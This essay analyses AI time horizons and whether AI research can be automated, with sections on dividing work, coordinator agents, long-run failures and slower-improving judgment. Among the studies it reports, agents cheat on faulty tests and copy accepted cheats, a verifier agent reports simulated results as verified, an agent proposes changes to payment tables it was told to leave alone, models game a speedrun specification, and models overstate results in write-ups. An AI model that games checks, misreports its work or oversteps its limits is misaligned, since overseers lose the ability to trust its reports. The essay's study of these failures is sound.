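The turns in Aghayi and LaToza's experiment were about as short as those in Ought's relay, so shortness alone can't explain why the relay did so badly. The relay players had to work out how to divide the puzzle while solving it. In the experiment, someone had already designed the program and decided what each function should do. The study didn't measure how much effort the design work took, and it covered only writing and debugging new functions, not changing an existing program. It supports the view that the work of building a program can be divided well once someone has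 a good design, but it provides little evidence on whether the design work can be divided too.

### One lab project from start to finish

A research project has both kinds of work. The team in the first section was testing whether a model learns mathematics better if its training examples come in order of difficulty. This table adds invented details to that project.

| Stage | Work to hand off in a few hours | What the team must remember | A result that would change the plan |
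|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Search for earlier attempts | Why the team expects an effect | Another team tried it and found nothing |
| Design | Estimate the cost; measure how much scores vary between identical runs | What "difficult" means, and how large a gain would matter | Identical runs differ by more than the expected gain |
| Build | Write a script that rates and sorts the examples | Every shortcut in the script | The training system shuffles the examples again after sorting |
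| Run | Watch the runs and restart any that crash | Which runs restarted, and with what settings | Training becomes unstable on the sorted examples |
| Analyze | Draw plots, calculate error bars, look for leaked test questions | Everything above | The gain appears only on long problems |
| Communicate | Draft the report and check its numbers | Which explanations the team has ruled out | A colleague suggests a simpler explanation |

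Most of the work in the second column suits an agent with a horizon of a few hours. The sorting script, for example, has a clear input and output, and a simple test can confirm that it doesn't lose any examples. Whoever writes it doesn't need to know what the team hopes to find.

The analysis is harder to hand off. Suppose sorting raises the model's score by two points, all on long problems. An agent that has only the results could plot them in an hour, and might suggest that learning in order of difficulty helps with long chains of reasoning. But the person who designed the script might remember that it rated difficulty using a small model, which failed on almost anything long. The script had therefore put nearly all the long examples at the end of training, so the larger model may have improved on long problems only because it had trained on long examples most recently. The next experiment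 should sort the examples by difficulty within each length.

That observation takes less than a minute, but it connects a shortcut from the first week with a result from the second. Good notes could have recorded the shortcut, but when the script's designer wrote them, nobody knew that length would matter, and hundreds of other details never did. An AI could read about all of them, so the notes wouldn't have to be selective, but it would still have to notice which detail explained the result.

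The discovery also makes some of the remaining assignments pointless. For example, another agent that was preparing a larger version of the first experiment should stop.

Some research projects are easy to divide. For example, a team that runs the same safety test on forty models can hand out the tests separately, because a surprising result for one model usually doesn't change how to test the next. The task horizon required to automate a project therefore depends on how often results change the plan, which can differ greatly between projects of the same length.

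### What horizon the coordinator needs

Someone has to write the assignments, connect results from different stages and change the plan. If a person does this, the agents only need horizons long enough for their own pieces, and progress is limited mainly by how much the person can supervise. A longer horizon might save less supervision time than you would expect. In its January 2026 note, METR warned that an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work.

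Full research automation also requires an AI to coordinate the project. As a rough guide to the length of that task, the person in the previous section's example spent about 22 hours writing instructions and checking results for a 160-hour project. If those 22 hours count as one task, because later decisions depend on earlier ones, an AI would need a 50% horizon of 22 hours to succeed at coordinating half of such projects. To succeed at 80% of them, it would need a 50% horizon of about 68 hours, according to Ord's formula.

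With good checks, the coordinator would need a longer horizon than the agents doing the research tasks. For the same success rate, those agents would need a horizon of 51 hours if checks catch 90% of errors, and only 6 hours if they catch 99%.

The 68-hour figure is probably too low for most research, since the plan in that example never changes. Every surprising result would add time to work out what happened and rewrite assignments. A newcomer would also need more than the 22 hours, since that figure is for a coordinator who already understands the project.

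On the other hand, coordination might itself be divisible. A company can replace a manager mid-project if the old manager leaves good records, and AI coordinators could be replaced every week. *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems* (2026) reports that a fresh agent with a thorough handoff document did better than one that had been working for a long time and had the full history, and was less likely to return to ideas that had already failed. With handoffs this good, each coordinator's horizon would only have to cover a week's work plus the time to learn the state of the project.

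This was one person's experience with a mathematical problem where he or she could keep a record of the best solutions so far. The sorting project has no such record, and nobody would have thought to highlight its most important detail. Nobody has measured how well AI coordinates projects of several weeks, with or without handoffs, so the horizon a coordinator needs could be anywhere from about a week to the length of the project.

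### Where long agent runs go wrong

Studies of shorter runs give some idea of how AI coordinators fail. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on questions that required searching for information. They had Claude read each run in full and identify the first error that led to the failure.

The errors typically occurred 18% of the way through a run and then stayed hidden for most of the rest of it. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents seldom acted on it. In one case, an agent assigned to verify results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

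The agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the original error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form.

These findings weaken one assumption behind splitting with checks, that an agent can return to the last good piece and try again. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restart would have repeated it. Several teams failed from the start because the managing agent gave them a garbled version of the task or a different task. A check on each piece wouldn't catch this if it only compared the work with the manager's instructions.

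But the study looked only at failures. If an agent noticed an error and corrected it, the run probably succeeded and wasn't in the sample, so the results can't show how often agents recover. Most of the runs were also short, with a median of 9 steps in the largest group. No person has checked Claude's analysis as a whole. But in 59% of the runs where a comparison was possible, the first error Claude identified was within one step of the error that human reviewers had considered decisive.

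Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied length more directly by adding subtasks to existing tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs of 2025 models on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. Success rates usually held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few added subtasks on websites, and later on operating systems and databases.

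Ord's formula predicts a steady decline without such a drop. If performance on research tasks also drops suddenly at some length, keeping every piece just below that length could help a great deal, even without checks. A coordinator would have to know that length, though, and in the study it differed widely between kinds of work. The study also measured length in subtasks, so its results don't translate into hours of human work.

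Wang, Bai and colleagues found that mistakes in planning and memory became more important as tasks got longer. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent never to touch a company's payment tables. Much later, the agent proposes deleting an index on those tables, even though the instruction is still in the text it can read. This is a problem for the idea that AI can replace months of experience by reading all the notes, because an agent can have a fact available and still fail to use it when it matters.

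### When errors spread through a team

A team of agents could catch more of these mistakes if its members noticed different things. The calculations in the previous section relied on a similar assumption, that failures on separate pieces are independent. But agents that see each other's work can also copy each other's mistakes.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, so agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. When agents saw a shared record in which a teammate's cheat was labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

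An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose forty agents work one after another, each on a piece with a faulty test. If each has an independent 7% chance of cheating, about three will cheat on average. If instead the checker accepts the first cheat and every later agent sees it, each later agent has a 94% chance of cheating, and the average rises to about 26. This is close to a worst case, because real projects wouldn't have a faulty test in every piece. But the agents are equally capable in both cases, and someone who had only tested them separately would expect three cheats.

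Better checking reduced the copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw the rejected cheats in the record went on to cheat themselves. Vaid suggests that the record showed them how to cheat as well as making it seem allowed, because it contained code that passed a test they couldn't pass honestly. A bad piece can therefore keep doing harm after a check has caught it if other agents can still read it, which the previous section's calculation leaves out.

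Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In an experiment with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. All the tasks were short programming problems, so the experiments don't show how often cheating would spread in research, or whether honest mistakes spread as easily.

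How agents passed on their work also affected how often they cheated. When the same agent continued to a new problem in one conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure was 39%. Passing on only notes therefore removed most of the effect. But each new agent would then have to reconstruct what the others knew from their notes, as Ought's relay players did.

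## Research work that is hard to check

Agents can recover from many of their mistakes if they discover them in time. When a program can test each attempt within seconds, they discover mistakes quickly and cheaply. In research, discovering a mistake may take an expensive experiment or the opinion of someone who has worked on the problem for years. The same model can therefore have a horizon of years on some tasks and hours on others.

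### Long tasks that are easy to check

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote the 2026 post that put horizons on easily checked software tasks at 20 times those on METR's suite. He meant tasks that a computer can check easily and that need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. A typical example is writing a replacement for an existing program, since anyone can give both programs the same inputs and compare the results. In March 2026, Greenblatt put the 50% horizon on such tasks between a month and several years, if agents could spend about as much as the human work would cost. He expected it to reach years to decades by the end of 2026. He expected the 90% horizon to be more like hours or days than months.

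Part of the evidence came from Greenblatt's own trials, in which he gave agents two software projects large enough to take a person years, along with guidance that took him an hour or two to write. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, they beat or nearly beat a large proprietary program in some respects, though their version had bugs and lacked some features. The code quality was low, and Greenblatt sometimes had to remind the agents of their priorities or tell them to keep going.

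Agents get this far by writing tests and then improving the program until it passes them. If an agent makes a bad decision, a test fails and the agent tries something else. Several AIs can write tests separately, so one AI's misunderstanding is less likely to go unnoticed. By the rough rule from Ord's formula, catching 95% of mistakes along the way would account for the factor of 20, though Greenblatt thought the true ratio could be well above 100.

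Easy checks also help in training, because an AI company can automatically reward a model for each success. But Greenblatt thinks they help more while the agent is working. He compared easily checked tasks with tasks that the company can check but the agent can't, such as a problem for which only the company has the answer key. He thinks AI does much worse on these tasks than on easily checked ones, and only somewhat better than on tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

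### One agent on both sides of a threshold

Greenblatt's forecast is hard to compare with a single threshold, even for easily checked tasks alone, because the result depends on the required success rate. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon on these tasks is five work years (10,000 hours) and its 90% horizon is two days (16 hours). A METR-style curve through those two points has an 80% horizon of about 170 hours. This agent has passed a threshold of one work year if the required success rate is 50%, has only just passed one work month at 80%, and is still short of one work week at 90%.

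The gap between the two horizons is wide because tasks of the same length vary greatly in how hard they are for the agent. Some year-long projects consist of many routine steps, while some two-day projects contain a step the agent can't manage.

The same post gives a bit under a 30% chance of full research automation by the end of 2028, almost double Greenblatt's earlier estimate. In a footnote, he explains that this figure is for parity, the point at which a company would lose less by firing everyone who works on AI research than by going back to the AI of 2020. For full automation, where firing them would slow research by only about 5%, his figure was perhaps 26%. His median date for parity was early 2031, about four years after he expected AI to reach horizons of years on one kind of task.

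These forecasts are consistent because little of the work at AI companies fits Greenblatt's description. Tasks that do fit include writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. Speeding up a full-size training run doesn't fit, because nobody can confirm that the change worked without paying for a large run, and the change may also slightly alter what the model learns. Greenblatt wasn't sure about building practice environments for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. A flawed environment can look fine, and it's unclear how much harm it does.

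A forecaster who required a horizon of several years but measured it on program replacement could therefore declare AI research automated long before it was. On METR's broader suite, the best models had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026. Multiplying by 20 gives 800 hours, or about five work months. Reaching Greenblatt's forecast of years to decades would take a multiplier of at least 100, which gives two work years.

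Agents can still struggle with a task that is easy to check if it depends on new ideas. Greenblatt gave the same setup a hard AI research task that was easy to check, in which the agents had to improve something that people had already optimized well. They made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week, compared with months of progress on the two software projects. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, and were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which ones to pursue.

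### Messier tasks and stricter judges

Like the tasks that suit AI best, METR's original tasks are self-contained and scored by a program. To see how this affected their results, Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks for "messiness" in the first version of their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by counting how many of 16 features each one had. For example, a task was messier if the agent could make a mistake it couldn't undo, if conditions changed while it worked, or if it had no way to check its answer. Models did much worse on the messier tasks. But even the messiest task had only 8 of the features, and Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. The paper therefore doesn't measure how well AI does on tasks as messy as research.

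Success can also depend on how the work is scored. In August 2025, METR published a comparison of automatic and "holistic" scoring, which means judging a piece of work as a whole. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. A reviewer then looked at passing solutions and found that the project could not accept any of them as they were, because they had problems such as missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

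On METR's suite, this model had a horizon of about an hour. Its horizon for writing code that a maintainer would accept without changes must have been much shorter, but no one can calculate it from a success rate of zero. METR later had maintainers review AI-written code that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a popular set of programming problems, and they would have rejected roughly half of it. The agents in that study had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer normally would, and many of the faults were of a kind that is quick to fix. The studies are therefore better evidence about whether people can use AI code without looking at it than about whether the code is close to being useful.

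The tasks in both studies required little judgment about what to work on, because the maintainers had already decided which problems needed solving. Someone with experience of the project could also recognize a good solution. In research, it can be unclear which problem to work on and whether a solution is good.

### METR's judgment tasks

In 2026, METR tested several models on more open-ended work. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had solved. On a separate open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research for leading-edge projects lasting several weeks.

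METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 on a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report on it. METR also used a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The speedrun is much easier to check, because the result depends on the training time and a test of the finished model, whereas someone has to read a Sunlight report and judge how good it is.

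By November, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", based mostly on its strong performance on the speedrun and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Improvement on verifiable tasks can raise a measured horizon considerably without showing that a model has become better at choosing what to study.

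*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added the longer tasks. It also included work that requires judgment, according to Newsroom America's summary of an account in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

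The second of these is probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection of rated arguments that METR (2026) used in its September test of Claude Opus 5.5. The models performed worse than humans on it.

METR's employees didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but METR called the performance of newer models such as Opus 5.5 at evaluation design "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, it had rated models "clearly below the bar". Both the employees' view and the newer rating can be right if the bar is lower than usefulness to METR. A design might be competent but not worth running because it measures something METR already knows or nobody needs to know. So "borderline" describes how close the models came to the bar, and doesn't mean that METR found their evaluations borderline useful.

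How bad this result is for the models depends on how well people would do at the same task. Researchers discard many of their own ideas, and METR's staff might find few of one another's first proposals useful. But a company that wanted AI to take over this work would need it to produce at least some proposals worth running. Otherwise, people would have to keep supplying the ideas.

It is also harder for an agent to make up for weak judgment when designing a useful evaluation than when writing a long program. In a program, the agent can keep fixing whatever fails. If it writes a hundred evaluation designs, it gains little unless it can recognize the best one, which takes much the same judgment as designing a good one. In his own safety research projects, Greenblatt got around the agents' poor judgment by having them work much more thoroughly, which meant a lot of extra low-value work. With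 this approach, they could do relatively straightforward pieces of research that would take a person between a day and a few weeks.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar shortfall on ordinary assignments. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

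### Inventing a training method

Two experiments in 2026 gave agents whole research problems. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one, in which Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a machine learning method as good as one that people had recently published. Epoch AI chose a method the models had never seen, so that they couldn't reproduce it from memory.

The method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that fails may receive only a signal that it failed. SDPO also gives the model feedback on its attempt, such as an error message, and uses the model to determine what it would have written with that feedback from the start. Training then makes the model more likely to write that without the feedback.

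The agents had to find their own way to improve training, and could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from SDPO, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If SDPO had raised a model's score from 50 to 60, GPT-5.6 Sol would have raised it to 51.5 and Claude Fable 5 to 50.2.

Fable 5 did far better on a research problem with a clear target. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* compared three models' attempts to speed up training an image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single graphics processor. As the title indicates, Fable 5 beat the state of the art (SOTA), the best existing solution. Both problems involve changing how a neural network learns, and in both you can measure whether the change helped. But Fable 5 could start the speedrun from a good solution that people had already developed,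 whereas to match SDPO it had to find a new approach.

Specification gaming means following instructions literally while defeating their purpose. A check that takes little effort to run can make it easy for an agent to work for a long time in the wrong direction.

In Epoch AI's experiment, both models' write-ups also overstated their results. A company that automated research would use such reports to decide which experiments to continue, and an AI coordinator that accepted the overstated results would put more resources into methods that barely worked.

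Epoch AI also tried two newer models with prior knowledge of SDPO. They did better but still didn't fully solve the problem, so lacking the right idea can't have been the only obstacle, at least for these models. They also had to identify which part of their knowledge was relevant and make it work.

A comparison with one invention is limited because people select a published method for having worked, and the comparison omits the many researchers who tried to improve training in the same period and found nothing. Fifteen percent of SDPO's gain might be more than a typical researcher would get from the same budget. But a company that planned to do without its researchers would need far more, since its progress depends heavily on the ideas that succeed.

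### Two papers that the original authors rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished studies, so the agents couldn't have found the answers online. The researchers who had done those studies judged the agents' papers, and they knew the problems better than an ordinary reviewer would. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the judges rejected both papers.

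The study came out of CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder for them to decide afterward that they had expected the results. Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. They saw the same failures when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different agent software.

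That repetition was worthwhile because the software around a model can greatly affect its results. *Evaluations and Measurement* describes a separate test in which GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software stopped discarding the model's private reasoning and kept summaries of earlier work. With only two setups, Kirgis and colleagues can't rule out that a third would have done better, but the failures weren't specific to one program.

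Two rejections are weak evidence on their own. Leading machine learning conferences accept only about a quarter of submissions, so two human papers picked at random would both be rejected more than half the time. The authors might also have preferred work that resembled their own. The logs are better evidence because they show that the agents could build and run experiments but had trouble with other essential parts of research.

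Knowing how long these projects take people would help, but research papers rarely include timings like those METR collects from its human baseliners. It is also hard to define which hours count toward a paper. A researcher may spend six months on approaches that fail and then three weeks on the one that works, and the paper would show only the three weeks. For scale, three people working full time for four months would put in about 2,000 hours, or one work year.

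### Is judgment on the same scale?

These results could mean that judgment is a separate ability that task horizons don't measure. They could also mean that judgment improves along the same kind of trend as coding but some years behind, in which case a forecaster can keep using horizons and require a longer one.

Both readings predict failure on whole projects, so such failures don't help much in choosing between them. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure. On METR's curve, with the slope used in earlier examples, a model with that horizon would succeed at about 9% of tasks that take a work month and about 1% of 2,000-hour tasks. It would almost certainly have failed to invent SDPO even if the job had been ordinary programming of the same length.

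The uneven results within each project are harder to explain by length. If engineering and judgment were equally difficult for the agents, you would expect a project of several weeks to fail at either one. Kirgis and colleagues saw agents complete all the engineering and still produce papers that experts rejected.

Short judgment tasks are even more useful as evidence, because length can't be the problem. Someone can read and rate a philosophical argument in minutes. A model with a horizon of 40 hours should succeed almost every time at tasks that short, yet models rated arguments less well than people did. Models can do worse than people without failing, and the people in the comparison may have been unusually good at the task. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI struggles with research only because research takes so long.

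Judgment may lag because of how AI is trained. As Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It's harder to use when success is ill defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. Greenblatt adds that AI's "taste" doesn't carry over well from one field to another and is improving much more slowly than its general ability as an agent. He suspects that taste depends mainly on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and that pretraining improves two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole.

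But AI can improve at similar rates on work of very different difficulty. Kwa and colleagues split their tasks into messier and tidier groups and found that success rates rose at similar speeds in both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons were growing about as fast for screen-and-click tasks as for software, even though the screen-and-click horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons double every four months, a gap of that size is a delay of roughly two years. Opus 5.5's progress at evaluation design, from clearly below the bar to borderline above it within a year, also suggests that judgment can improve quickly.

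AI companies are already handing over some decisions to their models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one model managing another's training from a fairly underspecified prompt. The article also reports Anthropic's June 2026 statement that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in work that Claude can handle, which Anthropic describes as incremental work between major changes of approach. This percentage is hard to interpret because it counts every decision equally. If an agent makes 95 choices about the order of experiments and a person makes the 5 that determine what the project is about, the person has made only 5% of the decisions but has set most of the project's direction.

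Real work inside companies should show whether the gap is stable, but the estimates conflict. In March 2026, Greenblatt thought horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks were only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that the gap wasn't growing quickly. Naam estimated that they were 33 times shorter at OpenAI that fall, and reports that the horizon there grew much more slowly from June to October than METR-style extrapolations predicted.

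Growth alone can't explain the difference between the two estimates. At 3.6 months per doubling, METR's horizons would have grown less than fivefold between March and November. Even if OpenAI's internal horizon hadn't grown at all, a ratio of three would have risen only to about 14. The estimates use different success rates, which could account for some of the remaining difference, but at least one of them is probably far off. Naam is right that a widening gap would be a serious problem for anyone extrapolating from METR's suite, but the evidence that it is widening comes from a few months of data at one company.

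### What a slower trend would do to a forecast

Even if judgment can be measured as a time horizon, that horizon may not double as fast as the one for coding. In the same comparison of domains, METR found that the horizon for self-driving was doubling only about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. That is still exponential progress, but at that rate the horizon would double six times in ten years, fewer times than software horizons now double in two years.

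To illustrate how much this matters, the table assumes that the best models have a one-hour horizon on research that depends on judgment, 40 times shorter than on METR's suite, and that automation requires a horizon of one work month (160 hours). Both horizons are invented. Going from one hour to 160 hours takes 7.3 doublings.

| Pace of improvement | Months per doubling | Time to reach one work month |
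|---|---|---|
| Recent pace on METR's suite | 3.6 | 2.2 years |
| 2.5 times slower, in line with Greenblatt's view of pretraining | 9 | 5.5 years |
| METR's figure for self-driving | 20 | 12 years |

A forecaster who allows for judgment only by lengthening the required horizon is assuming the first row. Adding the same 7.3 doublings to a threshold in METR's hours multiplies it by 160 and makes the forecast date a little over two years later. If judgment improves at the pace in the second row, that date is more than three years too early. No fixed multiplier would correct it, because the gap between the two kinds of work keeps growing. Lifland's separate allowance for missing feedback, which he estimated in months of progress, avoids this problem.

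So the disagreement is largely about speed, and a forecast needs a threshold and at least two measurements of judgment, taken some time apart. Current evidence favors tracking judgment separately, because models do worse than people at some judgment tasks that take only minutes, and there is good reason to think that current training methods improve checkable skills faster. The evidence doesn't show that judgment has stalled, and METR's results for evaluation design suggest that it hasn't.

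A better test would use judgment tasks of many lengths, from rating an argument in ten minutes to planning a month of experiments. If models did well on the short tasks and steadily worse on longer ones, METR's formula would give a judgment horizon that forecasters could extrapolate. If they did about equally well at every length, the formula's slope, β, would be close to zero and the horizon would be meaningless, because it would be extremely long for a model that succeeded on 60% of the tasks and extremely short for one that succeeded on 40%. In that case, a simple score, such as how often experts would act on a model's proposal, would be more informative than a horizon.

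Such tests take a lot of work to score. A program can mark thousands of coding attempts overnight, but METR's researchers had to judge the proposed evaluations themselves, and experts can disagree about whether an idea is good. A plan for a month of experiments might also take a month to check. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

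## How much AI research speeds up before the longest tasks are automated

AI can speed up research while people still do the longest tasks and make the hardest judgments. The speed-up depends on how much of the researchers' time AI frees and how much of their progress depends on other things, such as computing power for experiments.

### From a horizon to a labor speed-up

Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of a team's work and does it s times as fast as people would. Work that used to take an hour now takes people 1 − f hours and the AI f/s hours, so the team works

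1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast as before. If the AI is extremely fast, f/s is close to zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains when one part of it runs faster.

To apply the formula to task horizons, you have to know how a team's hours divide among tasks of different lengths. In this invented example, a team spends 30% of its hours on tasks that take less than a day, 30% on tasks that take between a day and a week, 25% on tasks that take between a week and a month, and 15% on longer ones.

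| AI can do tasks of up to | Share of hours (f) | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Limit if AI is extremely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| A week | 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| A month | 85% | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| Any length | 100% | 10 | none |

Automating the same share of the work speeds up research more when people have less left to do. Automating the first 30% of the hours makes the team 1.4 times as fast. Once AI does 85% of the hours, automating half of the remaining 15% doubles the maximum speedup, from 6.7x to 13.3x.

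The AI's speed, s, also matters more as AI takes on longer tasks. If reviewing the AI's work takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand, s can't exceed 10. This limit barely changes the overall speed-up while AI does only day-long tasks, but lowers it from 6.7 to 4.3 once AI can do month-long tasks.

An agent with a 50% horizon of one week fails at many shorter tasks and succeeds at some longer ones. Accounting for this, instead of treating the horizon as a clean cutoff, only lowers the agent's share of the hours from 60% to about 57%. On METR's curve, with the slope used in earlier examples, the agent would complete roughly 90% of the work in the shortest group of tasks, 65% in the next, 36% in the one after that and 12% in the longest. This estimate assumes that someone can spot the failed attempts without spending much time on them.

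The hours in the table also refer to the team's own work, which can be much harder for AI than tasks of the same length in METR's suite.

### Researchers can change what they do

The formula assumes that a team always needs the same mix of work. If coding took half of everyone's time and AI made it instant, people could do twice as much of everything else and would need only twice as much code.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a far larger increase in code output, with the company's engineers producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

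Kwa (2026), in a July note on METR's website, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for a researcher's total output. Kwa used the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is one half and other work stays the same, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This is more than the maximum of two under Amdahl's law, because researchers can use extra code in place of some of the other work. For example, they might write a program to test every setting instead of thinking about which one to test.

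The result depends little on how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers must have spent less of their time coding, so to produce eight times as much code they must have become extremely fast at it, which freed a lot of time for other things. If code is a good substitute, they probably spent more time coding, and their coding sped up less. Kwa got a factor between 2.75 and 2.91 for a wide range of assumptions, and between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code.

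The quality of the code is a bigger problem. In METR's early-2025 trial, open-source developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for similar tasks when they could use AI. If AI-written code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as long, a middle estimate from that trial, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate drops to around 2. Researchers may also be producing code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for viewing a project's dependencies. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, and others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

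### Why experiments limit the gain

Making researchers 2.5 times as productive doesn't make AI progress 2.5 times as fast. Suppose the team testing the order of training examples needs two days to write its code and eight days to train the models. If AI writes the code instantly, the project takes eight days instead of ten. The team can use the time it saves to choose better experiments, but it can't run more of them without more chips.

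In AI 2027's forecast, a 50% gain in researchers' productivity speeds up algorithmic progress by only about 15%. Algorithmic progress means improvements in how to train and run models, as opposed to using more computing power. Other estimates give researchers' labor a larger role. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. The same 50% gain would then speed up progress by 22%. Kwa cites a formula from Greenblatt in which labor has an exponent of 0.55, which would make the speedup 25%.

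Algorithmic progress is only part of AI progress, because companies also train models with more computing power each year. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the algorithmic share at perhaps 60% or 80%. It estimates that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but made overall AI progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast, since engineering is also only part of researchers' work.

The next table applies these steps to the invented team, using the limits from the first table and Cotra's square root. It assumes that algorithms account for 60% of progress and that training compute keeps growing at the same rate.

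| AI can do tasks of up to | Labor speed-up | Algorithmic progress | All AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| A week | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| A month | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

AI would have to do nearly all tasks of up to a month before the pace of progress doubled. If labor mattered as little as in AI 2027's example, progress in the last row would be only about 1.6 times as fast.

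### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the best evidence of actual research acceleration on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. The data included results for unreleased models and the company's forecasts for a future one. But METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

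METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised it.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the scores.

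The figure dropped to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The benchmarks are also becoming less informative as models approach the maximum scores.

Including unreleased models in the trend makes it much harder to argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. Mowshowitz notes that you can make that argument if you look only at public models.

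### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was substantially uncertain about this. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

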